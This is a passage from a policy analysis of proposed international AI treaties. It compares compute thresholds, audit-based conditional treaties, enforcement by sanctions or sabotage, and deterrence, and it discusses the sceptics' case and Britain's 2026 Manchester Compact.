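| Miotti and Wasil | 10²⁴ | Only a multinational consortium may train | 290 days |
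| MIRI | 10²⁴ | Ban | 290 days |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Regulation | 8 years |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban | 20 years |

MIRI's ban starts at a level 25 times lower than Bilge's. A looser limit is easier to accept and to verify, but it allows more capable models, and nobody knows at what size a model becomes dangerous.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would let developers train models above a compute threshold, subject to audits of their models, security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. Governments that reject a ban might accept this treaty because development could continue until auditors find a reason to stop it.

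The audits may not be good enough. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can change a model's results, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Someone must therefore decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. Miotti and Wasil would make developers prove that a model is safe. Righetti expects governments to need proof of danger instead, and suggests tests that would convince the public, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Under Righetti's approach, a treaty would restrain members only after someone produced strong evidence of danger, and it would not restrain outsiders, since they would never admit the auditors.

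### Which members are indispensable?

MIRI's draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Both countries are therefore essential, as are the places that control the chip supply chain, mainly Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

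Taiwan presents a diplomatic problem because China does not recognise it as a state. MIRI cites Taiwan's nuclear arrangements as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. It could accept similar inspections of its chip factories.

If China declined, the others could still deny it foreign chips and chipmaking machines, as the United States tries to do now. That might preserve a lead, but it could not enforce anything like MIRI's limit. The chips Huawei is estimated to produce in 2026 could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 40% efficiency, enough for 9,500 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each. American leaders would also have little reason to stop training while a capable rival continued.

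An agreement without the United States would be weaker still. About 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up there, so the other members would hold at most 28%. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in theory refuse to supply it with new chips and chipmaking machines, but Taiwan depends on American military support, and the United States would keep the chips it already has.

### What could members do to a violator?

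The draft sets out an escalating series of responses. Members would begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time for them, a member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and could not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government.

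The procedure is quick by arms control standards. A member suspected of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. That is fast enough for a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, which would need 290 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but too slow for a state that uses a million openly held chips for forbidden training, because they could finish the same run in three days.

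MIRI's historical examples suggest that these methods delay a determined government more reliably than they stop it. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, yet both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Sanctions did not make North Korea give up its weapons. The countries attacked militarily in these examples, Iran and Iraq, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so an attack on a data centre in China or the United States, which do have them, would be far more dangerous.

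Members would agree in advance not to treat a justified attack as an act of aggression, but outsiders would have made no such agreement. Lawyers also dispute how far the UN Charter's right of self-defence allows a state to strike before anyone has attacked it. The Security Council could not settle the matter against the United States or China, because both hold a veto. The evidence would need to be very good, because a mistaken air strike, unlike a mistaken fine, could start a war.

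### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could restrain states that never sign an agreement. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would hold back from seeking sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to disable the project, first by spying and covert sabotage and ultimately by striking its data centres. They think the major AI powers are already in roughly this position, and recommend making it more stable by explaining the likely responses in advance and building data centres away from cities.

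The proposal suits a world where some countries stay outside an agreement, because the threat of sabotage applies to them too. But nuclear deterrence relies on an attack being obvious to everyone, and progress in AI is much harder to see because it can come from better algorithms, which rivals can't photograph as they can a new data centre. Jason Ross Arnold, a critic of the proposal, calls this an observability problem.

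A state that does notice may have little time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat a project in which AI rapidly improves AI without human help as grounds for sabotage. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued for an earlier threshold, because by then a rival might be unable to confirm what was happening and act in time. A million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. In that time, a rival government would have to detect the run, judge how dangerous it was and decide whether to risk a war.

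The other main objection to deterrence is the risk of escalation, since each side might misjudge which acts of sabotage the other would tolerate. A state that feared a strike would also have reason to disperse, bury or conceal its data centres, which would make its progress harder to monitor and a false alarm more likely. An agreed training limit and inspections would reduce this danger by making it clearer to both sides what is prohibited and giving them earlier warning of violations. Deterrence is therefore more plausible as a way to enforce an agreement than as a replacement for one.

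### The sceptics' case

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that states cheat on their commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake. They expect that illiberal governments would never be bound by an AI treaty, and that any restraint by the United States would let others catch up. They also doubt that countries would give inspectors the access to models, data and code needed to verify compliance.

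MIRI agrees that an American pause alone would achieve little, but this argument is weaker against an agreement in which China also stops and American agencies can verify that it has. Inspectors' access to models is therefore crucial, and methods for examining a model without copying it are not ready.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the London think tank Chatham House, reaches a similar conclusion about present conditions. It argues that the United States has no incentive to let an international agreement constrain its companies, because it can regulate them itself, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. The report adds that many other countries care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it, and that the UN's need for consensus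 tends to produce weak agreements.

Even a government that intends to keep an agreement may have trouble making its own officials comply. In China, local leaders gain from growth and investment, and a successful AI laboratory would bring both. During the 2013–2017 national campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. Enforcement improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it relied on local officials to report clusters of a few hundred chips. But China's civil nuclear industry has worked with international inspectors for years, which suggests that central supervision and outside checks can succeed where the government considers them important.

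Wilkinson and colleagues think governments may act only after a crisis has made inaction too damaging. They recommend drafting treaties in advance and agreeing on which risks would be unacceptable, so negotiators do not have to start from nothing. MIRI also wants a text ready for when political support appears. Waiting is dangerous because the crisis might be the one the agreement was meant to prevent.

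### Where governments stood in late 2026

Britain has made the most prominent recent proposal. In September 2026 Burnham said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global AI agreement, and presented the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported the plan). On 30 November he named it the Manchester Compact and set out four aims, which the Prime Minister's Office calls guardrails:

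- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four limits training or restricts chips. They are closer to the conditional treaty, with its audits, than to MIRI's ban, and they don't yet include a power to stop a developer. A government could accept them without giving up much. That would make wide membership easier, but membership would then be little evidence that anyone was holding back on AI development.

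Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The British government has put this effort ahead of a law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The G20 is a reasonable place to start because it includes both the United States and China. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead but needs both countries to take part. Taiwan is not a member, so a G20 agreement covering chip production would need a separate arrangement for Taiwanese factories.

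A modest agreement could still lead to a stronger one. MIRI sketches a path that begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration, secure lines of communication and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on vital infrastructure. The two countries would then notify each other of large training runs, and later test inspections and negotiate limits. The Manchester Compact would fit early in that path. But a leading developer gives up much less by promising to be transparent than by promising to stop, so early success would be poor evidence that governments would go further.

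### Planning for some defection

Members that expect some outsiders to continue training dangerous models can treat the agreement as a way to gain time. How much time they gain depends on how many chips remain outside the agreement and how quickly the compute needed to train a given model falls. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. The table shows how long it would be before an outsider with a fixed stock of chips could train an equivalent model in a run of a year or less, using three of the estimates of progress discussed earlier.

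| H100s outside the agreement | Needs fall 1.57× a year | Needs fall 3× a year | Needs fall 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.6 years | 1.9 years | 11 months |
| 1,000 | 9.7 years | 4.0 years | 1.9 years |
| 100 | 15 years | 6.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 16 | 19 years | 7.7 years | 3.7 years |

An outsider with 100,000 H100s would not have to wait at all. The table assumes that outsiders benefit fully from the progress, but they may not if it depends on large-scale experiments or on research that members no longer publish. Reducing the largest stock outside the coalition from 10,000 chips to 1,000 roughly doubles the time available on any of these estimates. Members could use that time, and the more capable models they already have, to repair software and prepare other defences.

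Members could also lower the training limit as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, the limit has to fall by about 9% a month to keep out the same models. Miotti and Wasil propose that members review the limit at least once a year, but if they met only annually, it could be three times too high by the time they did. Under MIRI's proposal, the head of the technical body could tighten the limit immediately for 30 days, but after that either the United States or China could veto the change and restore the looser limit. Members could prevent this by agreeing in advance to regular reductions that continue unless both countries vote to stop them. A lower limit would still be harder to enforce.

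Defences that work no matter who builds the model do not require countries to join a coalition. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They think the speed at which AI's effects arrive will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities, and that this leaves time to reform institutions.

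Britain is combining diplomacy with domestic measures that a foreign developer cannot undo by refusing to sign an agreement. After a cyberattack on its welfare department that Burnham said was probably enabled by AI, the government ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. It has added £500 million for testing AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A planned law would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

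MIRI replies in its draft that resilience is worthwhile but insufficient. Some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may be much cheaper to carry out than to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have capable AI before hospitals and power companies have repaired their systems. A superintelligence might also invent methods nobody had prepared for. The two sides are partly planning for different dangers. Better cyber defences would reduce the harm if the owner of a smuggled cluster used AI to steal money or shut down a hospital, but they would offer much less protection if the cluster produced a system no one could control.
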